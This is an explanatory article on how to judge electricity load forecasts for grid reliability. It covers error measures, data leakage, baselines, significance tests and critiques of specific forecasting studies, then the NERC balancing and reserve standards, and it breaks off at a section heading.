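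Bias can be misleading too, because over-forecasts at night can cancel under-forecasts at the peak. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (Hong and Lee, 2026) therefore adds two measures to its tests on California's load. One is the share of hours in which load exceeded the forecast. The other is the reserve requirement, which is the extra capacity that would have covered the load in 99.5% of hours, expressed as a percentage of the forecast. The models below are recent networks that, like an LSTM, carry a state from hour to hour. All forecasts are for 24 hours ahead.

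| Model | MAPE | Hours under-forecast | Reserve requirement | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-Mamba, retrained | 3.86% | 31.2% | 12.75% | +508 MW |
| Mamba-ProbTSF, retrained | 3.84% | 64.3% | 17.45% | −326 MW |
| PowerMamba, trained on squared error | 3.95% | 38.4% | 12.91% | +371 MW |
| PowerMamba, retrained | 9.01% | 6.2% | 7.42% | +2,027 MW |

S-Mamba and Mamba-ProbTSF have almost the same MAPE, but on a forecast of 30,000 MW, an operator relying on Mamba-ProbTSF would need about 1,400 MW more reserve.

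A low reserve requirement can also be misleading, as PowerMamba's results show. Hong and Lee retrained the models with a loss function that gave more weight to extreme outcomes and penalized over-forecasting. Despite the penalty, the retrained PowerMamba over-forecast in almost 94% of hours. Its reserve requirement fell because the forecast already included the extra capacity. Hong and Lee call this "fake safety" and recommend reporting the bias and the frequency of over-forecasts alongside the reserve requirement.

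MAPE slightly favors low forecasts. Suppose load is equally likely to be 90,000 or 110,000 MW. A forecast of 100,000 MW has an expected MAPE of 10.1%, while a forecast of 90,000 MW has an expected MAPE of 9.1%, because its only possible error is divided by the larger load. The definition in PJM's *2015 ISO/RTO Metrics Report* (2015), a joint filing by six U.S. grid operators, divides by the forecast instead of the actual load. This reverses the bias, so a forecast of 110,000 MW scores best. The effect is small when errors are around 2% but grows as errors get larger.

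### Households, feeders and whole grids

Percentage errors depend heavily on how many customers the load includes. One household's load jumps when someone turns on an oven, and no model can predict the exact minute. Across a city, differences in the timing of thousands of such jumps largely average out. Sevlian and Rajagopal (2014), in *A Scaling Law for Short Term Load Forecasting*, note that forecast errors in earlier studies were up to 30% for individual customers and 1% to 2% for substations and power systems.

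To measure the effect, they used a year of records from over 180,000 customers of Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility. They put homes into random groups of between one and 100,000, forecast each group's load and fitted this formula to the errors:

MAPE = √(b₀/Wᵖ + b₁)

W is the group's average use per hour in kilowatt-hours. For a simple statistical model forecasting one hour ahead, b₀ was about 2,061, b₁ was about 2.31 and p was 0.88. An average home used about 1 kWh per hour, so W roughly equals the number of homes in the group.

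| Homes in the group | MAPE given by the formula |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 100 | 6.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.7% |
| 100,000 | 1.5% |

The first term shrinks as the group grows, because the households' separate habits average out. The second term remains in groups of any size, and can include weaknesses in the model and errors that affect all customers at once, such as those from an unexpected cold front. Going from 10,000 homes to 100,000 therefore brings almost no improvement.

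The level at which errors stop falling also depends on the method and how far ahead it forecasts. In *Distribution System Load and Forecast Model* (2014), a day-ahead forecast stopped improving at about 100 homes, with an error of 6.47%. PJM's day-ahead errors are far smaller.

The same model's average error can look excellent or poor depending on the load it forecasts. In *Peak-Aware Short-Term Load Forecasting Across Distribution Grid Aggregation Levels*, Chattopadhyay, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) tested the pretrained model Chronos-2 on day-ahead forecasts. Its mean absolute percentage error was 7.68% for Swiss postal areas, 15.81% for British substations and 22.80% for British feeders, the low-voltage lines that deliver power to small groups of customers. A 20% error could therefore be a good result for a feeder, even though 4% would be poor for the US grid operator PJM.

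Even on a single feeder, percentages can be misleading, because the same error is a smaller percentage of a larger load. Chronos-2's MAPE was lower in high-demand periods (16.14%) than the rest of the time (23.36%), although its errors were larger. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues divided the errors by each feeder's recent near-peak demand instead, the average was 0.138 in high-demand periods and 0.091 otherwise. MAPE is not useful when load is close to zero, because small errors become very large percentages. If a home draws 0.2 kW and the forecast was 0.5 kW, the error is only 0.3 kW, but the percentage error is 150%.

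Companies that run local networks may need a different measure. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tests whether a forecast predicts overloads, meaning currents high enough for long enough to melt a fuse. The score counts missed overloads and false alarms. A forecast with a higher MAPE could score better if its errors came at times when they caused neither.

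Whole grids are also difficult to compare, for several reasons listed in the six operators' 2015 joint filing. Some regions have more variable weather or more factories with irregular demand, and errors in different parts of a large region can cancel out. Operators also make their day-ahead forecasts at different times of day.

### Skill scores and the choice of baseline

A skill score avoids some of these problems because the model and the baseline forecast the same load. A score of 0% means they did equally well, 100% means the model made no errors, and a negative score means the baseline was better.

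*Day Ahead Electric Load Forecast* (Wood, Ogliari and colleagues, 2023) tested LSTMs on seven load datasets, using the last 10% of each as the test set. The inputs were past load, calendar information and components of the load that vary at different speeds, with no weather data. The LSTMs were compared with two baselines. One repeated the load from a day or a week earlier, whichever had worked better on the training data. The other was SARIMA, a standard statistical model that forecasts from recent loads, recent forecast errors and the loads one cycle earlier.

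| Load | Skill against repeating past load | Skill against SARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Residence | 14% | 10% |
| Hotel 1 | 18% | −6.3% |
| Hotel 2 | 28% | 0.2% |
| Manufacturing plant | 24% | 73% |
| Distribution network | 32% | 32% |
| Italian transmission network | 56% | 63% |
| Electric vehicle charging station | 63% | 54% |

The scores range from −6.3% to 73%, and both extremes come from the comparison with SARIMA. At the first hotel, the LSTM's RMSE was 60.05 kW and SARIMA's was 56.5 kW. At the manufacturing plant, the LSTM's RMSE was 451 kW and SARIMA's was 1,697 kW, but repeating past load gave 595 kW. The 73% is therefore due more to SARIMA's poor performance than to the LSTM's accuracy. SARIMA may have done badly because the plant's load followed a weekly cycle much more closely than a daily one.

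A grid operator's most useful baseline is the forecast it already uses. Wood and colleagues found that the LSTM's RMSE on Italy's transmission network was 56% lower than that of a forecast that repeated past load, but they did not compare the LSTM with the forecast used by Terna, Italy's grid operator.

The model and the baseline also have to be tested on the same days. Hong and Lee compare their best model's MAPE of 3.68% with 4.55% for the California grid operator's own forecast, and list the difference as a 19.1% improvement. The operator's figure comes from nine days of a heat wave in July 2024, while the model's comes from tests over a much longer period. Hong and Lee offer the comparison only as context, and it does not show that their model would have done better in the heat wave.

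A model's ranking can also depend on which hours are scored. On the British feeders, averaging the past seven days' load at the same time of day gave an overall error about 3% lower than Chronos-2's, but in high-demand periods Chronos-2's error was 31% lower than the seven-day average's. Part of that advantage arose because Chattopadhyay and colleagues used Chronos-2's 70th-percentile forecast, the level that load was predicted to stay below 70% of the time. A forecast deliberately set high will usually do better in hours chosen because load was high.

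### Whether operators should use MAPE

Alison Silverstein, a consultant who previously worked for the Texas utility commission and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, told S&P Global (2023) that MAPE is a "wholly inappropriate" way to evaluate operators' forecasts because "what matters is not the mean but the misses". She was speaking after a December 2022 storm in which errors reached 9%. Operators usually aim for no more than 3%.

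The arithmetic supports her. If the peak error is 1.8% on 30 days and 9% on one, the month's average is about 2.0%, well within the target. Over a year, one such day would raise the average by only 0.02 percentage points.

Ordinary forecast errors cost money every day. Travis Kavulla of the power producer NRG Energy told S&P Global that overestimates can lead operators to commit plants nobody needs, while underestimates can lead them to pass up slower-starting plants that would have been cheaper. On a grid with an average load of 100,000 MW, cutting MAPE from 2% to 1.5% over a year would reduce the average hourly error by about 500 MW. An operator that judged forecasts only by its worst days would miss most of that benefit.

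Averages are also better than the largest miss for tracking routine performance. A month contains about 720 hourly errors, so a faulty weather feed or an outdated model can show up in the average within weeks. The largest miss depends on a single hour, and it tends to be higher in longer tests because they include more unusual days.

Silverstein's objection is therefore strongest when someone uses MAPE as evidence of reliability. An operator can publish the large misses alongside the average. PJM's report for January 2026 gives the monthly averages, then lists each day on which the peak error exceeded 3% and explains what went wrong.

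## When a test result can be trusted

The same model can have very different errors depending on how researchers test it. *Hybrid CNN–LSTM Model With Soft Attention Mechanism for Short-Term Load Forecasting* (Ullah, 2025) reported a MAPE of 0.63% for forecasts one step ahead and 3.27% for forecasts several steps ahead on the load of American Electric Power, a utility in the PJM region. On New England's load, the figures were 0.44% and 2.73%. Comparing the one-step figures with an operator's day-ahead error would make the model look much more accurate than it is.

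A useful test gives the model only information that existed when the forecast was due, and requires it to beat the best forecast the operator already had. Researchers call it data leakage when a model learns from information that would not have been available. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) covers biomedical research, but its definition of leakage, which depends on the moment of prediction, is general. For example, today's load at 18:00 is a fair input to a forecast issued at 20:00, but leakage in one issued at 10:00.

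### Splitting by date

Splitting load records by date, with the test set last, keeps a model from training on hours that come after the ones it is tested on. If hours are assigned at random instead, the load at 15:00 on a July Tuesday may go into the test set while the loads at 14:00 and 16:00 stay in the training data. If those two loads were 118,000 and 122,000 MW, a flexible model can get close to the 15:00 load by memorizing them. A real forecast never has the load from the following hour.

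Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, compared random splits with splits by date for an LSTM that forecast daily temperatures, using 1,462 days of records. With the same amount of training, random splits gave errors 8% to 10% lower. Some of that gap may reflect easier test days, because a random split draws them from the whole record, while a split by date takes them from the end.

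They also tested a less obvious mistake, cutting the data into windows before dividing it into training and test sets. An LSTM learns from overlapping windows, and neighboring windows share most of their days, so this mistake puts some of the same days in both sets. With a single split by date, it usually changed the measured error by less than 5%. The effect was larger in tenfold cross-validation, which divides the record into ten blocks and tests on each one after training on the other nine. In the worst case, the mistake lowered the measured error by 20.5%, from 2.89 degrees to 2.30.

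Most of those ten blocks have training data on both sides, which probably explains the larger effect. As a result, even with clean windows, the LSTM trains on years after the test block. This kind of cross-validation is common in other fields, but a grid operator can't train a model on data from after the period being forecast.

### Scaling, inputs and tuning

Test data can also leak into training when the inputs are prepared, for example when a researcher scales the whole dataset to between 0 and 1 before splitting it. If training loads run from 10,000 to 30,000 MW and the test set reaches 32,000 MW, the highest training load becomes 0.91 instead of 1, so the training data contain information about the higher load in the test set. The effect on the average error is usually small, but forecasts are affected most on the days of record load that matter to operators.

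Rolling averages can give away far more. Suppose one input is the average load over three hours, and the last of those is the hour to forecast. If the average is 110,000 MW and the two earlier loads were 100,000 and 110,000 MW, simple arithmetic gives the answer:

3 × 110,000 − 100,000 − 110,000 = 120,000 MW

A model with these inputs would look almost perfect in a test, but control-room operators could not use it because they could not calculate the average in time.

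Test-set leakage through tuning is harder to detect because it happens through the developer's choices. Developers try many versions of a network with different window lengths, numbers of units and learning rates. Suppose 20 versions all have a true MAPE of 2.5%, and chance moves each one's test result up or down by about 0.1 percentage points. The best of the 20 will show about 2.3% on average. If the developer selects that version by its test error and publishes the error, the apparent improvement is due to luck. Developers therefore choose between versions on separate validation data and use the test set only once, at the end.

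### Successive start dates, several years and regions

A single test period can be unusually easy or hard to forecast. The last 15% of a three-year record is about five and a half months, too short to include both a full summer and a full winter. Researchers can evaluate a model on more of the record by repeating the test from successive start dates, a method known as rolling-origin or walk-forward testing.

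Hong and Lee tested models on California's load by training each one on the first 180 days, then having it forecast the next 48 hours once a day for about 90 days. They then added those days to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process. They used the last 30 days before each retraining for validation and computed the scaling from training data only. For the state as a whole, this produced 477 forecasts. The record runs from November 2023 to November 2025, so after the first 180 days it contains only one full winter.

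Each forecast should also start at the hour when the operator needs it. MISO tracks its day-ahead performance using the forecast it produces at 14:00 the day before, according to *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes* (2025). That study therefore forecast 33 hours from 14:00 and scored only the last 24, which make up the next day. PJM scores the 18:00 version of its peak forecast, so a competing forecast issued at 10:00, in time for PJM's market, would be compared with one that had eight more hours of information.

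Results can also differ between regions. *EnergyBench* (Genov, Martinez Alonso and Bergmeir, 2026) describes a daily test, begun in October 2026, that compares dozens of models with grid operators' own forecasts of the next day's load, prices, wind and solar power in European markets. Over 18 days, the two models closest to the operators in accuracy had 1% to 11% less load error than the operators in Belgium, the Netherlands and the joint German-Luxembourg market, but 41% to 59% more in France. Someone who tested these models only in Belgium could have reported that they beat the operator's forecast.

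### Observed and forecast weather

Many studies give their models the temperatures that weather stations recorded during the hours being forecast, but an operator forecasting tomorrow's load has only weather forecasts. Weather records are easy to download, while old forecasts are harder to find.

The table uses five hot afternoons in PJM as an example, each with a peak of 140,000 MW. Load changes by 2,600 MW per degree Fahrenheit, which is PJM's figure for hot days. The last column adds the effect of the temperature error to the model's own error.

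| Day | Error in forecast temperature | Load error with observed temperature | Load error with forecast temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −2°F | +1,000 MW | −4,200 MW |
| Tuesday | +1°F | −1,500 MW | +1,100 MW |
| Wednesday | +3°F | +800 MW | +8,600 MW |
| Thursday | 0°F | −1,200 MW | −1,200 MW |
| Friday | −2°F | −500 MW | −5,700 MW |
| MAPE | | 0.7% | 3.0% |

Both columns use the same model, but its error with observed weather is less than a quarter of its error with forecast weather. With forecast weather, the model under-forecasts Friday's load by 5,700 MW, which the test with observed weather doesn't show. The temperature errors in the example have an RMSE of 1.9°F. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) gives an RMSE of about 2.5°F for official next-day high temperature forecasts in individual U.S. cities. The regional figure should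 be lower because errors in different cities partly cancel across a region the size of PJM.

Observed weather can also exaggerate the difference between two models. If model errors and weather errors are independent, their squares add up:

total RMSE = √[(model RMSE)² + (2,600 × temperature RMSE)²]

With a temperature RMSE of 1.5°F, errors in the weather forecast contribute 3,900 MW to the load error. A model with an RMSE of 2,000 MW on observed weather would then have a total RMSE of about 4,380 MW. Replacing it with a model whose RMSE on observed weather is 1,000 MW would lower the total to about 4,030 MW. The error reported in the study would be halved, but the operator would see an improvement of 8%.

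The size of the problem depends on how sensitive the load is to temperature. *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid* (2025), a study set in Hydro-Québec's system, puts the effect of a 1°C temperature error at hundreds of megawatts but does not derive the figure. *Short Term Load Forecasts of Low Voltage Demand* (2018) found that temperature data, whether observed or forecast, barely improved load forecasts for small local networks. In the first month of EnergyBench, weather data changed the load forecast error of most pretrained models by less than 5% in either direction. That month was October, which is mild in much of Europe, and the effect could be much larger in a cold January.

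A fair test on past days requires archived weather forecasts and a record of when each one became available. Genov and colleagues freeze their weather data at 11:30, half an hour before the market closes. They accept a German regional forecast only if its run began at least 3.5 hours earlier, and a U.S. or European global forecast only if its run began at least seven hours earlier. Weather centers need that time to calculate and publish the forecasts. On six of the first 32 days, the German forecast arrived with values missing for the next day. A test that used the completed archive months later would probably have missed those failures.

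Observed weather is still useful for separating errors in the load model from errors in the weather forecast, which is how PJM uses it in its daily backcast. A paper can do the same, as long as it does not present the result as day-ahead accuracy.

### Baselines that are hard to beat

Even the simplest baselines differ widely in strength. In EnergyBench, repeating yesterday's load gave about 1.9 times as much error as repeating the load from the same day last week, because load differs between weekdays and weekends. A model with 40% less error than the weekly baseline would have 69% less error than the daily one. Reporting only the second figure would be accurate but would make the model look much better.

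*Neural networks for short-term load forecasting*, by Henrique Hippert, Carlos Pedreira and Reinaldo Souza, reviewed and evaluated neural load forecasting in 2001, long before LSTMs became common in the field. Yin Zheng cites the review for general background in the 2026 study of part of PJM, in which an LSTM had a MAPE of 0.72%. The study is a good example of testing against a weak baseline.

Yin Zheng compared the LSTM with a random forest, gradient boosting and two other methods. The other four methods all had a MAPE between 9.89% and 9.95%, which suggests that their inputs limited their accuracy. The LSTM received the load for each of the previous 168 hours, while the other four apparently received only the hour, weekday and month. Without recent load or weather data, any method would forecast the same load for a hot Tuesday in July as for a cool one. The comparison therefore shows how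 much recent load helps an hour-ahead forecast, but it provides little evidence on whether an LSTM uses recent load better than a random forest would. The study also omits a useful baseline, a forecast that repeats the previous hour's load.

The study also mislabels one of its results. It reports the LSTM's RMSE as 95,925 MW, about three times the average load. That figure is the mean squared error, and its square root, the RMSE, is 310 MW.

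An operator's own day-ahead forecast is a much harder baseline to beat. European grid operators publish these forecasts alongside the loads they later measure. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) cites evidence that the forecasts can be improved using only their own past errors. For example, if an operator has forecast 2% too high every morning for a month, anyone can subtract 2% from its next morning forecast. A new model should also beat this corrected forecast. Otherwise, its advantage over the operator may come from correcting repeated errors that simple arithmetic could correct.

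In EnergyBench, the two closest single models had 4% and 6% more load forecast error than the grid operators' own forecasts, and the uncertainty ranges for these differences included zero. The error was 22% higher for LightGBM, a form of gradient boosting trained on two years of data, and 72% higher for the pretrained TimesFM 2.5. None of these models had seen the operators' private data, so matching the operators' accuracy would have been impressive.

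Such comparisons are fair only if both forecasts predict the same quantity. At midday on one sunny day in the Netherlands, the transmission operator metered a load of about 6,000 MW, while total consumption was about 17,000 MW, because solar panels supplied the rest. A model trained on one series and scored on the other would show large errors even if it predicted its own series well. Operators also revise their load data after publishing them, so a score can depend on when the researcher downloaded the data. In Denmark, ten of the operator's published daily forecasts stopped around 11:00 and ended with a zero, which the EnergyBench software read as a forecast of no load for the rest of the day. Genov and colleagues discarded those forecasts, which almost any model would have beaten.

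### Differences that could be chance

If two equally good models forecast a year of load, one of them will almost always have the lower average error. The usual check is the Diebold–Mariano test, which looks at how the gap between two models varies from day to day:

dₜ = (error of model A on day t)² − (error of model B on day t)²

DM = average of dₜ / standard error of that average

If the models were equally accurate, a test statistic above about 2 or below about −2 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Researchers can use absolute errors instead of squared ones. Suppose model A's daily absolute error is 40 MW lower on average over 365 days, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 600 MW. If the days were independent, the standard error would be 600/√365, or about 31 MW. The test statistic would be 40/31, or about 1.3 in size, and chance alone would produce a gap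 this large about one time in five.

Days are rarely independent, because the same model can do better for a whole week during a heat wave or holiday period. If these runs reduce the information in the test to that of 120 independent days, the standard error rises to 55 MW and the evidence weakens further. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* uses a standard error that allows for runs of similar days. Before calculating it, the paper averages the differences across cities, because New York and Philadelphia often share weather and should not count as two separate tests.

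Whether a test result can be trusted also depends on the period over which errors are summed. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) applies the test to 730 days of price forecasts, but adds up the 24 hourly errors in each day before comparing models. An over-forecast at noon can then cancel an under-forecast at 18:00. In load forecasting, this would hide the errors that leave an operator short of power at the peak.

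Hong and Lee's results show why the test is worth running. They found no significant difference between two of their recurrent models, PowerMamba and S-Mamba (p = 0.89). Equally accurate models would show a gap at least this large 89% of the time. PowerMamba beat the LSTM (p < 0.001), and a transformer beat PowerMamba just as clearly.

A significance test cannot make an unfair comparison fair. Yin Zheng reported p-values of 0 for the LSTM against all four other models. The difference was certainly not due to chance, but the LSTM had recent load as an input and the other models did not. More data would only have given stronger evidence that a model with recent load beats models without it.

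### Pretrained models that may have seen the answers

Developers of pretrained models do not always publish what their training data contain. If the test data were included, the model has already been trained on the values it is supposed to predict. Overlap can also be indirect, as when a model trained on Belgian load from 2022 is tested on Dutch load from the same year, because the two countries share weather, holidays and economic shocks.

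In *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting*, Pan and Ezzat (July 2026) looked for signs of this contamination. They tested how well four pretrained models forecast electricity prices, not load, on a well-known dataset from a 2014 forecasting competition and on new data from 2025. TOTO 1.0 was the best of the four on the old data but fell behind two of the others on the new data. Its developers trained it partly on private data and have not said which years that data covers.

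The drop is consistent with contamination, but Pan and Ezzat note that market conditions and the data also differed. Prices spike much more sharply than load, so a model's ranking could change for reasons that would not apply to a load forecast. The result is a good reason to test pretrained load models on recent data, but it is weak evidence that any particular load result is contaminated.

A live test prevents models from training on the test outcomes, because those outcomes have not happened yet. EnergyBench locks every forecast before the market closes at noon and scores it after the operators publish the actual loads. However, its record was only 32 days long and covered a single autumn month. Genov and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose which comparisons to report after seeing the results.

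### An LSTM paper that claims reliability

Maity and Tukarul say their LSTM is superior to a feed-forward network in "forecasting accuracy and reliability". Their test had these features:

| Feature | Details |
|---|---|
| Data | Three years of hourly consumption in "a metropolitan area", from 150 to 520 kWh |
| Split | By date: 70% training, 15% validation, 15% test |
| Forecast | The next hour, from the previous 24 hours |
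| Weather | Temperature, humidity and wind speed in the dataset, with unclear use in the model |
| MAPE of the LSTM | 2.42% |
| MAPE of the baselines | GRU 2.75%, feed-forward network 6.12%, ARIMA 6.78% |
| Significance test | None |

Maity and Tukarul split their data soundly and tuned their settings on the validation data, but it is less clear where the data came from. Their dataset reference leads to AEP's load in PJM, which averages about 14,700 MW, judging by Ullah's errors. But their average of 312.5 kWh per hour is what a few hundred homes use, so either the units are wrong or the data came from somewhere else. This affects how good their MAPE of 2.42% is, since it would be remarkable for a few hundred homes but modest for an hour-ahead forecast of a large utility's load.

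It is also unclear whether the model used weather data. Maity and Tukarul list weather variables among the inputs, but they describe each training example as 24 hours of energy consumption and suggest in their discussion that adding temperature and humidity could improve the model. If the model did use weather data, it used records from the dataset, not archived forecasts.

The large gap is between the LSTM and the feed-forward network. Another recurrent network, the GRU, came within 0.33 percentage points of the LSTM, and without a significance test, that difference could be due to chance. The study did not compare the models with a naive baseline or an operator's forecast. It did include ARIMA, but ARIMA is SARIMA without the daily cycle, so it is at a disadvantage on hourly load. The study measured average errors and correlations over a test period of five or six months, but not how often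 the forecast would have left an operator short of power. Maity and Tukarul acknowledge that they did not test other regions or longer trends.

### The 1.431 MW error

One reported error for ERCOT seems implausibly small. In the introduction to *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience*, Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia (2026) say that an earlier model by the same research group "reduced MAE to 1.431 MW". ERCOT's load in their data ranges from 29,360 to 85,435 MW, so an average error of 1.431 MW would be about 0.0025% of a typical load.

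In the results, the same model has an MAE of 1,431 MW and a MAPE of 2.53%. These figures are consistent, since 1,431 MW is 2.53% of a load of about 56,600 MW. The introduction evidently has a decimal point instead of a comma, which makes the forecast error look a thousand times smaller.

The newer model by Abubakkar and colleagues has a MAPE of 1.18%. Parts of the test are strong, since they trained the model on data from 2018 to 2022, tuned it on 2023 and tested it on all of 2024 and 2025. But the model forecasts only the next hour and uses observations from three Texas weather stations. The weakest baseline, a linear regression, has a MAPE of 11.1%, and the paper doesn't compare the model with ERCOT's own forecast. We therefore can't tell from the 1.18% whether the model would improve on the day-ahead forecast ERCOT already uses.

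### Five models in one pipeline

Studies often prepare the data differently for each model, so one model may beat another because its data was better prepared. Xing and Kaheh (2026), in *Fair Benchmarking in Short-Term Load Forecasting*, gave five models the same inputs: calendar information, weather, the load one hour, one day and one week earlier, and rolling statistics. They trained the models on data from 2021 and 2022, used the first half of 2023 for validation and tested hour-ahead forecasts on the second half. Errors are on a scale from 0 to 1. R² is the share of the variation in load that the forecasts account for.

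| Model | RMSE | R² |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.018 | 0.994 |
| Average of LightGBM and random forest | 0.022 | 0.991 |
| Random forest | 0.030 | 0.983 |
| Transformer | 0.111 | 0.759 |
| LSTM | 0.140 | 0.626 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 0.164 | 0.757 |

The three neural networks did far worse than the tree-based models, though the shared inputs did not suit them. One of the three, the Temporal Fusion Transformer, combines an LSTM with attention. An LSTM processes a sequence of hours, but here it received a single row of numbers for each forecast. Xing and Kaheh then retrained the same LSTM on windows of up to 168 hours and reported an RMSE of 0.002 and an R² of 0.970, which they described as an order-of-magnitude improvement.

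Those two numbers cannot be on the same scale as the table. RMSE divided by √(1 − R²) gives the standard deviation of the load, which should be the same for every model tested on the same hours. It comes to about 0.23 for both tree models, the transformer and the first LSTM, but only about 0.014 for the retrained LSTM. On the original scale, an R² of 0.970 corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.04. The retrained LSTM is then more than three times as accurate as before, but still behind the random forest and LightGBM. (The Temporal Fusion Transformer's figures give 0.33, so its RMSE may also be on a different scale.)

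LightGBM's lead needs a separate check because one of its most influential inputs was a three-hour rolling average of load, and Xing and Kaheh do not specify whether the average stops before the hour being forecast. If it includes that hour, it is partly calculated from the load the model is meant to predict. They also tested statistical significance only among the tree models, on a single six-month period. The benchmark is good evidence that data preparation can matter more than the choice of model, but it does not establish that tree models beat LSTMs at day-ahead forecasting.

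### A vendor's five days

Enverus, which sells energy data and forecasts, compared its day-ahead forecast with PJM's for January 26 to 30, 2026, just after a major winter storm. Its *Precision Power Forecasting* (2026) gives a MAPE of 1.83% for its own forecast and 3.89% for PJM's, or 1.77% and 4.08% in peak hours.

PJM forecast badly that week, with peak forecasts more than 5% too high on two of the five days. But its average hourly error for all of January was less than half the figure in the comparison. Enverus already knew the results when it chose the five days, and a seller can nearly always find a week in which its product did better. Enverus also does not state what time either forecast was issued.

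PJM's forecasts were consistently too high over those days, while Enverus' were lower. Any forecast that tended to run low would have done well. If PJM's forecasts had been 3.9% too high in every hour, cutting each one by 3% would have reduced the error to about 0.8%, well below Enverus' 1.83%, without any new information about the load.

Enverus aims its comparison at power traders, who could have profited that week by expecting less demand than PJM did. A grid operator also needs to know how the model performs when load exceeds the forecast, and a week when PJM forecast too much load offers little evidence about that.

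## What reliable grid operation requires of a forecast

Operating reliability is the grid's ability to balance supply and demand in real time and withstand sudden failures. NERC's definition, quoted in ps-wiki's *Operating Reliability* (2025), covers events such as short circuits and the unexpected loss of equipment. The grid has to withstand them without cascading blackouts or damage.

Operating reliability depends on spare capacity as well as forecast accuracy. A 4% under-forecast may have no effect on customers if enough spare capacity is running, but a 1% under-forecast can contribute to a shortage when capacity is already tight.

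### Having enough plants and having them running

NERC divides reliability into operating reliability and adequacy, according to ps-wiki, an online glossary of power-system terms. Adequacy means having enough resources to meet customers' needs over the long run. Planners in PJM and MISO aim for a loss-of-load expectation of one day in ten years, meaning that shortages occur on an average of one day per decade, according to ReliabilityFirst, which oversees grid reliability in parts of both regions. They simulate many combinations of weather, load and plant failures to work out how much capacity the region needs to meet this standard. PJM (2025) uses it to set capacity requirements for future years, including 2027/2028.

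A region can meet the ten-year standard and still run short on a particular evening. Suppose it has 165,000 MW of working plants and load peaks at 140,000 MW at 18:00. If the operator forecast 130,000 MW and started only 137,000 MW of plants, the region is 3,000 MW short before setting aside any reserve. It has another 28,000 MW of plants, but any that take ten hours to start would have to have been started by 08:00.

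### Area control error

Leaving out small corrections for meter errors and, in the western grid, for clock time, the formula for area control error (ACE) is:

ACE = (actual net exports − scheduled net exports) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the frequency bias setting, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). It represents how strongly the region is expected to respond to frequency changes. A negative ACE means the region is generating too little.

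Consider an operator with a bias setting of −1,000 MW per 0.1 Hz that planned to export 500 MW. Load is higher than expected, so the region is importing 300 MW instead, and frequency has fallen to 59.98 Hz:

ACE = (−300 − 500) − 10 × (−1,000) × (59.98 − 60) = −800 − 200 = −1,000 MW

The limit on ACE depends on frequency. Under the formula in NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, this operator's lower limit in the eastern grid would be −1,458 MW at 59.98 Hz, so the operator is still within bounds. At 59.96 Hz, the limit would tighten to −729 MW and the same 800 MW shortfall in exports would give an ACE of −1,200 MW. The operator would then have 30 minutes to get back within the limit.

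NERC also scores each operator over 12 months. The calculation multiplies ACE by the frequency error for each minute, so a region does worse when it is short of power while frequency is low. Being short while frequency is high improves the score, because the shortage then helps bring frequency down.

Neither measure includes the load forecast. If a forecast is 3,000 MW too low but running plants can raise their output by 5,000 MW in time, ACE can stay close to zero all day.

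### Contingency reserve and emergency alerts

Contingency reserve is capacity that an operator keeps ready to replace a sudden loss of supply. NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard* sets the minimum at the most severe single contingency, which is often the loss of the region's largest plant. After a large enough loss, the operator must return ACE within 15 minutes (NERC, 2015) to zero, or to its value before the loss if that was negative. An earlier version of the standard allowed another 90 minutes to rebuild the reserve, according to NERC's *Petition Approval (BAL-002-WECC-2)*.

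Operators hold primary reserve, which can respond within 10 minutes, for sudden losses, so they need other capacity to cover load that climbs above the forecast over several hours. PJM's primary reserve requirement was 3,500 MW in May 2025, according to RTO Insider's *PJM OC Briefs* (2025). Under-forecasting a 140,000 MW peak by 2.5% would be an error of the same size, and an operator that used its primary reserve to cover it would have none left if a plant failed.

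When supplies run low, a reliability coordinator, the body that oversees the grid across a wide area, can declare an energy emergency alert. There are three levels:

| Alert level | Condition of the grid |
|---|---|
| EEA 1 | All available plants are in use, and the operator is concerned about keeping its contingency reserve. |
| EEA 2 | The operator cannot meet expected demand by normal means and turns to measures such as public appeals and paid cuts in demand. It still has its minimum contingency reserve. |
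| EEA 3 | The operator cannot keep its minimum contingency reserve, and involuntary power cuts are imminent or under way. |

During an alert, NERC can excuse an operator from the ACE recovery rule if it has used its contingency reserve to deal with the emergency and the remaining reserve is smaller than its most severe contingency. The operator must also tell its coordinator about these conditions and provide a recovery plan with a target time.

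### NERC does not limit forecast error

FERC, the federal commission that approves NERC's standards, lists five nationwide standards on balancing. None of them sets a maximum load forecast error.

| Standard | What operators must do |
|---|---|
| BAL-001-2 | Keep ACE within its limits |
| BAL-002-3 | Hold contingency reserve, use it after a sudden loss and restore it |
| BAL-003-2 | Provide enough automatic response to changes in frequency |
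| BAL-005-1 | Measure ACE accurately, with the system that calculates it available 99.5% of the year |
| BAL-007-1 | Assess whether energy supplies will be sufficient over the coming days or weeks |

BAL-007-1 is the only one of the five that directly addresses forecast demand. FERC approved it in February 2025, and operators must comply with a slightly revised version starting April 1, 2027, according to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026). NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2024) defines each assessment as covering five days to six weeks and starting no later than two days after the operating day.

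Operators must test a base scenario and several more difficult ones, including demand above the forecast and a loss of fuel supply. NERC's *Near-term Energy Reliability Assessments* does not specify how much higher than forecast the demand should be. If an assessment predicts a level 2 or level 3 emergency, the operator must carry out a plan it has already written.

A single limit on forecast error would be hard to justify, because an operator whose load is harder to forecast can compensate by holding more reserve, and a limit on mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) would do little to prevent rare large under-forecasts. But without a limit, compliance with the balancing standards is not evidence that an operator's forecasting model is accurate.

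### Turning forecast error into reserve

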